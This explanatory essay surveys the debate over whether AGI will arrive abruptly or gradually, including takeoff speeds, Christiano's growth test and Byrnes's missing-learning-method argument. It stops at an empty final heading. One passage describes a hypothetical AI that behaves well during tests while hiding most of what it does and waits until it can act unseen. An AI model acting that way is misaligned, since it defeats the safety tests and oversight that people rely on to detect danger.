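# Will AGI arrive as a jump from today's AI, or by degrees?

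## What exactly do the two sides disagree about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work without human help. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at essentially all of that work. Today's leading AI systems are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks. Developers first train these networks to predict text, then use rewards to make high-scoring answers and actions more likely. Researchers disagree about whether AGI will follow from these systems and, if so, how.

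On the jump view, AGI comes through a zero-to-one transition, in which an ability or its effects go from nearly absent to fully present with no useful stage in between. Systems before that transition have much less effect on the world. On the gradual view, AGI comes after systems that are nearly as capable and consequential, so much of the upheaval is already under way when it arrives. The two sides also argue about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level, or just below it, to superintelligence.

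Part of the disagreement is only about what the word AGI means. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has collected competing definitions, including two from OpenAI: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The first definition requires even the earliest AGI to be smarter than people, while the second allows a system that is slightly better than people at most jobs and hopeless at the rest. Steven Byrnes (2025) uses a stricter test in *Foom & Doom 1*: an AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. Some people use looser definitions and hold that AGI is already here.

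### Four claims that often travel together

The jump view usually comes as a package of four claims, and much confusion follows from treating them as one.

One claim is that today's systems differ from AGI in kind because of their design. On this view, LLMs lack some ability or learning method, and no amount of extra computing power or engineering can make up for it. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, firmly believes this, though he grants that he could be wrong. He expects AGI to come from a different class of algorithm.

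Another claim is that the systems before AGI matter little compared with it. This claim is about consequences, and it could be false even if LLMs lack an ingredient of AGI, since an incomplete machine can still change an economy. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in a long online chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence abruptly ended it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expected weaker systems to be transforming the world well before then.

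People also make a claim about time, that the step to AGI is sudden. Christiano, as quoted in the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, instead expects incredibly powerful AI to come after "AI which is merely very powerful", probably by some years.

The last disputed claim is that the first AGI will immediately be far more capable than humans. It might be, if it thinks faster than people and already knows most of what they have written down, but it might also start out only as capable as a mediocre colleague.

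The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all of these claims. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that AGI "does not represent a discontinuity in the properties or impacts of AI systems", and that nobody would need to act if a company announced it. The table compares their answers with those of the other three, as of the dates shown.

| | Do today's systems differ in kind from AGI? | Do they matter little beside it? | Is the step sudden? | Is the first AGI at once far above humans? |
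|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2021) | Probably; their generality is shallow | Yes | Yes, in its effects | Within hours to a few years |
| Byrnes (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes; zero to two years | Yes, or very nearly |
| Christiano (2018–2021) | No | No | Probably not | No, but progress is very fast by then |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | No | No | No | No |

People who expect AGI to arrive suddenly also tend to expect it to differ in kind from today's AI, but neither belief implies the other. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of the debate, Scott Alexander sketches a sudden step with no difference in kind. Developers keep making the same kind of model a hundred times larger, with modest results each time, until one enlargement produces AGI. A difference in kind could also arrive gradually, if somebody finds the missing ingredient but the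 first version works badly and engineers spend years making it work well.

People next to each other in the table also disagree. Yudkowsky puts much weight on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Byrnes thinks a sharp takeoff doesn't need this. In his view, an AI good enough to do excellent AI research is already good at nearly everything else, so the critical part is over before self-improvement begins to matter.

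Christiano's view is even further from Narayanan and Kapoor's, although all three reject the jump view. He expects upheaval within years and isn't certain that it will be gradual. Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to depend on long-term diffusion, in which organisations slowly adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. They call AI a "normal" technology and compare it to electricity, a comparison that allows for very large effects. In a passage the Center quotes, they reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

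### A jump to AGI, and a jump after it

The phrase "hard takeoff" has long covered two different events. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, named them separately in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). He called a jump to AGI "sudden emergence". *Sudden emergence*, an entry in the online reference work Issawiki, defines it as a run of mostly inconsequential systems followed by an abrupt leap to an extremely capable one. Garfinkel called the jump from AGI onward "explosive aftermath". Issawiki's *Explosive aftermath* describes this as the hypothesis that AI systems improve extremely rapidly to superintelligence once the first highly capable one exists.

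AGI might appear abruptly and then improve slowly, because each further gain needs new chips, new factories or long experiments. Or it might arrive after gradual, visible progress and then improve very rapidly. Christiano's position is close to the second. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an interview in which he says safety researchers roughly agree that by the time AI reaches human level, progress "has probably exploded", and that they mainly disagree about what happens before then.

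The older arguments for recursive self-improvement support an explosive aftermath, because they identify a level of ability at which progress must already be very fast. They do not show how progress behaves before that level. AI might speed up research a little, then more, then enormously, and the same runaway would follow. Self-improvement implies sudden emergence only if AI below some threshold can hardly improve itself at all.

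The claim that AI will improve explosively after AGI also differs somewhat from the claim that the first AGI will be far above humans. An explosion would happen over a succession of systems after AGI, whereas the first AGI could be superhuman on the day its training ended and never improve again.

### How fast is a "slow" takeoff?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, his slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano later defined "slow" differently, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

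Alexander estimates that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. So a "slow" takeoff includes a period when the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does now, which most people would call an upheaval. On Bostrom's scale, a process that took several years would count as moderate.

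The two scales also start from different points. Bostrom's measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Christiano's tracks the growth of the world economy and can start well before AGI. The same future could be slow on Christiano's scale and fast on Bostrom's if world output doubled over four years and AI then went from human level to superintelligence in a week.

Other researchers who expect continuous change give similarly short timelines. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a "slow" takeoff as going from automated science to an unrecognisable world in a matter of years. Cotra suspects that most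 people who doubt the danger from AI expect no takeoff at all, and think that automating research would only speed it up modestly or keep it from stagnating.

Some writers have tried to replace the term "slow takeoff." Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Raemon argues that a smooth takeoff may well bring superintelligence sooner, because useful AI speeds up AI development early, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI doesn't help much until near the end. That holds if the two futures are otherwise alike, including in how hard AGI is to build. Yudkowsky objected to a similar claim by Christiano on this ground. People also disagree about when superintelligence will come within reach, and those who expect a gradual approach have usually given later dates.

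### What is supposed to be continuous?

"Smooth" progress can mean that the technology, its measured ability, or its effects on the world change smoothly. Yudkowsky's main complaint against the gradual view is that its supporters shift from one meaning to another.

Technology here means the parts and methods inside a system, which nearly always have precursors. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. He says its methods were only slightly new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in how well machines played.

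An AI's effects on the world also don't always grow in step with its ability. AlphaFold 2, a later DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding them, unlike its predecessor. Yet in 2021 Yudkowsky saw little impact on the world from either system, since people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time on approvals. If permission to act is the bottleneck, better design tools change little until some system can bypass it altogether. Alexander gives the toy example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about it. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

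Even if a laboratory made an abrupt technical advance, its effects could still spread over decades while firms, courts and hospitals worked out what to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on this possibility.

Testing either side's claims against data requires a definition of a jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity in years of past progress. If a score has been rising by five points a year and one new system raises it by fifty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. The method suits measures such as a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* instead reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in ability or in its rate of change. Very fast growth along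 a single curve doesn't qualify. For example, output that doubled in eight years, then in four, two and one, would grow sixteenfold in fifteen years without any break in the pattern.

Yudkowsky can accept a smooth curve of test scores, so such a curve doesn't by itself refute his version of the jump view. He objects to the inference that precursors with "95% of the technology should at least have 10% of the impact". Christiano thinks roughly that inference is sound, because a slightly worse version of a very useful thing is normally still very useful, and people work hard to build it. Byrnes disagrees with Christiano because he denies that LLMs are a slightly worse version of AGI in the first place.

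### Two worlds, and why it matters which one is real

Yudkowsky once guessed in a TED talk that superintelligence was "zero to two" breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer, the network design behind LLMs. Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, pointed out that it matters a lot whether the number is zero. If it is, Tyre says, people already have every insight they need. Companies scale up present methods, and successive models progress from intern to junior developer, senior developer, researcher and beyond. The later stages might take only months or weeks, but none is skipped. If the number isn't zero, LLMs become superhuman in various fields but still cannot do open-ended discovery, because at least one technique is missing. Once someone tries the last missing technique, the resulting system could immediately use an overhang of existing resources and abilities, such as chips, recorded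 knowledge and machine speed. Tyre argues that it might therefore be "born superhuman".

The disagreement affects how much warning we would get before AGI and how useful safety tests on earlier systems would be. If no insight is missing, AGI will come from enormous, expensive training runs in data centres, which governments can see and choose to restrict. If one is missing, the decisive event may be someone having an idea. Byrnes guesses that his brain-like AGI could be trained on something like a single consumer gaming chip, and that tens of thousands of groups could do it once the method was known. Watching data centres would then help only a little. If progress is gradual, researchers can also study systems just below human level and correct their safety methods before the next model. If AGI depends on a missing insight, years of tests on LLMs may describe the wrong kind of machine, and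 safety methods must work on a system that nobody has yet been able to examine. Even with gradual progress, tests might not reveal the danger. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing and so has reason to behave well and wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to act. Tests could therefore look reassuring right up to the last small step.

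## Why do some researchers think today's AI lacks something AGI will need?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues from the human brain that at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less one learning method repeated across about a hundred million similar units. Their connections start out random, and with experience the cortex learns to see, talk, control a body and do science. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the six or so layers in each unit do, but the theories contradict each other and have produced only toy simulations. Byrnes reasons that somebody with a correct and complete theory could write a program that did everything the cortex does, which nobody can do yet.

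Byrnes also expects the missing piece to be fairly simple, because the instructions for a brain have to fit in the genome along with those for the rest of the body. People with that one brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the savannah. He calls whatever made this possible a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He thinks LLMs lack it and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

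It is hard to dispute that brains use some such method, but it is less clear that the method is undiscovered. One commenter on the essay cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The brain might run something close to what LLMs run, but researchers don't recognise it because living cells can't do the calculations in the same way. The commenter adds that several network designs now match the transformer without clearly beating it, as one would expect if data and scale were the main limits. But those designs could also share a deeper limit, since developers train them all to imitate human text.

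### Imitation and its ceiling

When certain words appear in a certain context in an LLM's training data, the LLM becomes more likely to produce those words in that context. Training this way quickly gives it a great deal of human ability. Byrnes thinks it also leads to a natural ceiling around existing human knowledge, beyond which it's unclear how to make the model much better.

People learn from each other differently from how LLMs learn. Someone who hears something they don't understand notices and says "huh?" instead of learning to repeat it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as the children who developed Nicaraguan Sign Language did, but Byrnes says an LLM that had never trained on language would not start producing it.

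If a machine could learn as people do, nobody would have to adapt it to each new job. Economists who see AI as an ordinary technology expect people to do research and development for every new use, such as an industrial design process. Researchers who expect LLMs to reach AGI think AIs will eventually do that work, while Byrnes thinks it will be unnecessary. A person piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot improves within hours, without anyone first redesigning their brain.

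Byrnes believes that LLMs will fall short of AGI, and imitation would explain why. He writes that he won't argue for this belief in the essay, and that it should be clear "quite soon" whether he is right. All his later estimates depend on it.

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in his 2021 debate with Christiano, where he treated the generality of language models as shallow. A shallowly general system covers many subjects because it has learned many patterns, each of which works on cases close to the examples it came from. A deeply general system has a method of reasoning that also works on subjects that are new to it. The two are hard to tell apart when the questions resemble the training data. Learning more patterns makes a shallow system broader but not necessarily deeper, so LLMs could improve for years and AGI could still come as a jump.

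### From irrelevance to superintelligence in thirty person-years

Byrnes splits the path to superintelligence at the point when a new method first does something impressive that LLMs can't. He says nobody knows how long the whole path will take, and guesses 5 to 25 years. But once the new method reaches that point, he expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, over 0 to 2 calendar years. At the low end, a single training run would take the system past that point and to superintelligence in the same week.

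Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLM-based systems take over AI research. By his reading, *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years, at least thirty thousand times as much work. Both routes are fast, in *AI 2027* because the AI workforce grows faster than the improvements get harder, and in Byrnes's version because the remaining problems are easy enough for a small team.

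Byrnes puts nearly all the work before the split because the new method would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. An LLM, by contrast, has human-level material to copy from the start. Byrnes thinks any obstacle that could keep such a from-scratch system from superintelligence would also have kept it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so a system that could do those things would have few obstacles left. If its developers did get stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the remaining tricks, since the details would make sense once somebody understood the outline.

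Byrnes also expects the computing requirements to be tiny. He guesses that training would take at most a thousandth of the computation developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI probably trained mostly that year, took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new method would need about 2×10²². Another commenter estimates that a human lifetime involves very roughly 3×10²³ operations, and that buying that much computation in 2025 would cost $200,000. On those figures, Byrnes's system would need about a fifteenth as much, at a cost of around $13,000. Byrnes bases his guess on what he thinks the brain computes, which is disputed.

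Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a slow rise has to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

### What might be missing?

Researchers describe what is missing in different ways, but a common candidate is learning on the job, often called continual learning. When a company releases an LLM, it normally stops changing the network's connections, so the model starts each task with the same skills plus whatever notes someone gives it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for the Dwarkesh Podcast, made the lack of continual learning his main argument in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small LLM tools for producing the podcast. He found it "genuinely hard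 to get normal humanlike labor out of LLMs", and he thought this, rather than stodgy management, was why large companies had not transformed their work with them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* that once the technology is ready and he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the job is done. The person learns once how to get the AI to do the task, and the AI can keep doing it. This works well for a task that stays the same, but less well for a job in which the useful knowledge changes every week.

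Another ability that today's AI may lack is learning from few examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". An LLM is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it may still fail on a simple variation of a familiar problem. Developers can partly compensate for this because they pay for the training once and can then run as many copies as they like. That helps most with programming, where examples are plentiful, and least where examples are scarce.

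Some people doubt that LLMs can form new concepts. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, sees "very little evidence" that today's systems can pose deep questions or open up major new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, without that ability. Today's AI may lack the ability, but it may also matter less than people assumed.

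The last ability that today's AI may lack is running a long project unaided. Byrnes imagines humans with the limits of current AI trying to found a company. They could do parts of the work, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. This looks more like a matter of degree than the other candidates do, because AI systems have been finishing longer and longer tasks. But long projects may also depend on those other abilities. For example, a programmer who finishes one part of a large system understands the rest of it better, and may then rethink the whole plan.

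Byrnes attributes all these gaps to one missing learning method, so one discovery would fill them together. If they are separate problems, researchers will probably solve them at different times and get some use out of each solution. Patel expected continual learning itself to come by degrees, as LLMs gradually got better at learning a task from a few examples in the user's request.

### Wouldn't somebody have found it already?

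One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that AI companies spend many billions of dollars a year looking for better methods, so they should already have found a much better one that fits on a gaming chip if it existed. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential are rarely invented years after they first become possible, but he lists a few that arguably were, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and nuclear chain reactions. He also points out that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite the promise of a million-dollar prize and eternal fame. He guesses that the problem is just hard, and a proof can take generations to find even if it looks elegant in hindsight.

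The transformer shows how long such a delay might be. Patel reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented it two years earlier. By 2017 many researchers already knew about attention, its central operation, which lets a network pass information between distant parts of a text. Two years is a real delay, but much shorter than the decades researchers have spent failing to work out how the cortex learns.

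Yudkowsky guesses that "zero to two" breakthroughs as large as the transformer remain. Google researchers designed the transformer to improve machine translation, and it did. Its wider importance became clear over the following years, as others tried it on more text and then on images. The next breakthrough of that size could also start out as a modest gain on an existing task. It would then count as one of Yudkowsky's breakthroughs without causing the sudden change that Tyre expected from a missing insight.

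A more recent case is reasoning models, which are LLMs that developers train, by reward, to work through a problem at length before answering. They were arguably the largest publicly known advance of 2024 and 2025. OpenAI had a prototype by November 2023 and released the first reasoning model, o1, about ten months later. Later versions improved step by step. Patel (2026) writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that developers first got the method working on school mathematics and simple programming, and that it later proved useful in many other fields. Byrnes can fairly answer that this method improved LLMs, which already worked, whereas there would be nothing to improve in his new method until it worked too.

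Another objection is that LLMs will reach superintelligence before any new method is ready. Byrnes disagrees, for the reasons above. A further objection is that LLMs might discover the new method themselves, which would make it one more step in a continuous process of AI improving AI. Byrnes expects humans to have the idea, with LLMs as helpful research tools like Google or a programming library. If LLMs do discover the method, he isn't sure he cares, because he is concerned with what happens afterward.

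### A weaker version would come first

The most detailed criticism is a long reply beneath *Foom & Doom 1*, probably by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The commenter grants Byrnes's premise of a new method but argues that takeoff would still be slower than Byrnes expects, because someone will have an inefficient, partial version before anyone has the complete method. Developers could combine that version with LLMs, and progress might then roughly follow the old trend or speed up without a sudden jump.

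The commenter also answers Byrnes's question about the bottleneck, saying that an early system might need a thousand times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at a number of specific tasks. Cutting that to human efficiency would take time, and until then progress would depend on how fast companies could gather chips or factories could make more. So somebody with a much larger cluster would have a system that automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

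A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. The commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet these models took many years to develop. Even AlphaZero is a doubtful precedent for quick development, since chess and Go programs in general took years to progress from the level of weak human players to that of the best.

Byrnes argues against combining the new method with imitation. He thinks that if Alice had a module in her brain that made her repeat whatever Bob said in the same situation, it would get in the way of her understanding. In his view, a system that still relied on imitation would be no better than an LLM. The commenter replies that people do learn from each other's behaviour, whatever one calls it, and that developers only need to find some profitable use for human data. The commenter seems right about the incentives. A company with a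 half-working new method and an excellent LLM would certainly try to combine them, though nobody knows whether that would work.

Another commenter questions why the brain's method should be a single trick. Evolution mostly keeps changes that help straight away, so the method might consist of, say, twenty innovations, each useful and hard to find. Researchers with half of them might have an AGI that was very expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled person. Someone else replies that researchers may not follow the route evolution took. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copied a finished engine part by part might get no motion until the last part was in place.

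Byrnes accepts that his system would "work worse before it works better". He says only that nobody will find it impressive until it is nearly complete, because LLMs will do everything better until then. This makes his estimate easier to defend and less dramatic. The thirty person-years start when the new method overtakes LLMs, so improvements in LLMs would delay the start.

### What the results of 2026 did to the argument

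By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had solved, in 88 hours, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. They had no human proof to copy, so AI can't be strictly limited to existing human knowledge. Byrnes had already responded to earlier results of this kind in mid-2026, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. The obvious explanation for those results is reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, on problems whose answers a computer can check. Byrnes agrees that RL matters a great deal, but he argues that imitation matters far more.

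He illustrates the comparison with made-up numbers. Suppose a network with random connections has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RL then raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, imitation has supplied about 322 bits and RL about 10. He also cites experiments from 2025 in which models without RL could solve much the same problems as models with it when given up to about a thousand attempts. He warns that those experiments used older open models, and that another 2025 paper reached the opposite conclusion.

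Knowing that most of a model's knowledge came from imitation doesn't tell us how far RL can take it, as Byrnes's own reasoning about long problems shows. If a proof needs twenty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If RL raises the figure to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time. Byrnes says that nobody should call this a new way of solving the problem. He may be right, but after RL the model can produce proofs that no one has seen, which it couldn't do before.

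Byrnes has a better argument about the kind of knowledge that results. AlphaZero trained for 72 hours and surpassed everything that chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. A teenager who becomes an expert in number theory spends years building ideas that her younger self couldn't have followed. But Byrnes says that mathematicians could understand the AI results of early 2026 with concepts they already had. On this view, LLMs extend human mathematics by small steps, and nobody has yet seen one build a large new body of ideas by itself. This fits Ord's observation and is narrower than the 2025 claim of a ceiling.

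He still holds the underlying belief. In a comment on the 2026 essay, he wrote that people can do a kind of "figuring things out" over long periods that LLMs cannot, "not now and not ever". But he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He is confident that future LLMs couldn't wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and then settle the galaxy. LLMs could fall well short of that and still do most human work, so the prediction does little to help judge whether they differ in kind from AGI.

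The results of 2026 also weaken Byrnes's comparison with the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem like the one OpenAI's agents solved. The comparison still partly holds, since the hypothesis defeated some of the best mathematicians for well over a century and an undiscovered learning method could be just as hard to find. But Byrnes chose it as a case where brilliant people search for an insight and fail, and AI turned out to be good at that kind of search, so the example now also supports the objection that AI will find the method first. His expectation that LLMs would remain ordinary research tools looks weaker too. Patel notes Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. If AI does find the method, Byrnes has to rely on his other answer, that it makes little difference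 who finds it.

### Patel's change of mind

Patel argued throughout 2025 that missing abilities would hold AI back. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he described companies that build practice environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that if AI models were close to learning on the job by themselves, there would be no point in teaching them these skills beforehand, and that if they were not close to learning this way, AGI was not imminent.

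On 13 November 2026 he announced that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. In 2024 the models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and two years later they were settling questions that leading mathematicians had worked on for decades.

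Patel thinks AI models will find AI research even easier than mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs of conjectures, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which they can test by trying it. The work rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and current models have both.

Patel still thinks these abilities are missing. Eleven days later, answering his critics, he said that AIs are still worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his mind about how long the gap will last. He thinks that AIs with a narrow talent for AI research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the resulting systems would be general in the way people are. This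 offers a way out of his dilemma from December 2025, because the skills that developers teach in advance may be enough to automate the research that makes teaching them unnecessary.

People can accept that AI research is speeding up but reject this last step. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering behind large training runs. He thinks this will make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that evidence of faster AI research is only evidence about AI research. Many sceptics think progress will slow after that research speeds up, because AIs will need data from fields where it is hard to collect. Measurements inside an AI company can't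 show whether these sceptics are right.

Patel's critics also doubt that AI research is as easy to score as he assumes. Cindy Wu, for example, says that most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel replies that good measures exist for the abilities that models lack. Researchers could measure how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or train it only on text from before 1700 and see how quickly it arrives at general relativity. It would be very hard to call an LLM an imitator if it did well on the second test.

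## Why do others expect AGI to follow systems that are nearly as capable?

One reply to Byrnes was that somebody would have a partial, inefficient version of his new method before anybody had all of it. The best-known general form of this argument comes from Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*. It doesn't depend on LLMs. Whatever AGI turns out to be, Christiano expects people to build something almost as good beforehand, and he expects that earlier system to transform the world. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

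1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so somebody builds it first.
2. An AI slightly worse than the most powerful kind would change the world almost as much, with economic growth nearly as fast and military power nearly as great.
3. So the most powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Christiano wrote about "incredibly intelligent" AI rather than AGI, so he had something closer to superintelligence in mind. He expects, for example, that AI that makes world output grow by about 50% a year will come before AI that makes it grow by 100%, probably by years. He understands people who expect a jump to think that growth will go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

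Neither premise establishes how much earlier the worse version comes. If it came only an hour before the full one, both premises could be true and the conclusion would still be false, since nobody would have had time to use it. Christiano therefore also needs the gap to last for years, and he relies on economics to argue that it would.

### Why money would fill the gap

Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train a less capable AI that could still transform the world, because six months of profits from it would have been enormous. Somebody would have made that investment, and somebody else would have made a similar one before that. Each profitable stage attracts investors and rivals, so by the time anyone gets close to AGI, a large industry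 is already working on every promising approach.

It is hard to get far ahead in a crowded industry, because when thousands of well-paid people have already looked for easy improvements, a newcomer seldom finds a huge one. Christiano therefore predicts small steps in crowded fields, with big jumps in neglected ones, where one good team can leap ahead. In 2021 he put world spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year, with another $100 billion or so going into research on computer hardware, and he expected the total to reach trillions before the most powerful systems arrived.

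The rest of the essay considers reasons AGI might be an exception, and Christiano usually answers by describing an intermediate case. Powerful AI might spread through the economy much faster than today's AI does, but he argues that AI of intermediate power should then spread at an intermediate speed. Another objection is that removing the last human from a process could suddenly remove a bottleneck. Christiano replies that by then the human will only be improving the output slightly, so removing them will change little.

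He has a similar answer for people who think AI will improve abruptly once it is general enough to learn anything given enough time. If that kind of generality is so useful, designers will accept a slow or expensive system to get it early. The first fully general AI would then be weaker than a person and improve from there. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but he pointed out that we still wouldn't know how long the weak stage would last. The developers might give the same system a hundred times as much computing power the following month.

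### The growth test

Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that people could check, so he defined it as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. By the same reasoning, he expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two.

Output that grows at a yearly rate r doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, or about 23 years at 3%, four years at 19% and one year at 100%. The table applies the test to invented five-year paths. Growth is steady within each year, and each path ends in the first year in which output doubles.

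| Growth in each of five years | Output after four years, compared with the start | Slow takeoff? |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 100% | 1.13 times | No |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 30%, 100% | 1.42 times | No |
| 3%, 3%, 30%, 60%, 100% | 2.21 times | Yes |
| 10%, 20%, 35%, 60%, 100% | 2.85 times | Yes |

The third path counts as slow even though growth is ordinary until two years before output doubles in a single year. So the test rules out a jump from a normal economy, but it doesn't guarantee a long warning.

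History gives some reason to expect the world to pass Christiano's test. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Nobody kept economic statistics then, so even those exceptions are uncertain. Christiano chose the threshold roughly so that a fast takeoff would be faster than anything in the historical record.

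One weakness of the test is that output figures poorly reflect very large improvements in only part of the economy. Imagine that people spend half their money on things AI can make cheaply and half on things it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the same shopping costs 55% of what it did, and people can afford about 1.8 times as much of everything. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, they can afford 2.0 times as much. The two AIs would be very different, but the growth figures would be similar. A world could therefore be in upheaval and still fail the test.

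### Does a near-complete precursor do nearly as much?

In a September 2021 commentary on the essay, Yudkowsky accepted that any powerful AI will have precursors, because somebody can always look back and find some. But he said they need not have had much effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. He said nobody launched a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its design and a tenth of its transactions. He also cited chimpanzees, the Wright brothers' first aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor to show that a nearly complete precursor may achieve little.

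This objection relies on an ambiguity in "slightly worse", which can mean that a system lacks a few of the right parts or that it achieves slightly less. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about the parts. He was claiming that earlier systems could do practically the same things as the most powerful system.

That reply is consistent with his premise about effects, since a system that can do nearly as much will probably matter nearly as much. But it makes his other premise, that such a system comes first, harder to defend. There is almost always an earlier system with most of the parts, but it is much less obvious that there is one with most of the ability. Yudkowsky described an AI project that barely works until somebody tells the team about one missing training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but thought it seldom happens to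 the best system in the world, because its developers have already used the easy tricks.

The game of Go was one case with reasonably good numbers. Players and programs have Elo ratings, which rise when they win and fall when they lose. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year before DeepMind entered the field. The strongest successor of AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, a gain that would have taken sixteen years at the earlier rate but took about five. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead of the trend, then raised that to about ten after rechecking the figures.

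Christiano accepted that this was a large jump. He explained that very little money had gone into Go before, so a large laboratory could advance quickly simply by trying. He also argued that most of the lead came after the programs had reached the level of the best humans, and that reaching that level was not very surprising. On his account, Go shows what can happen in a neglected field. This doesn't refute his argument, but it shows how much the argument depends on AGI coming from a crowded field.

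### Would the money go to the right place?

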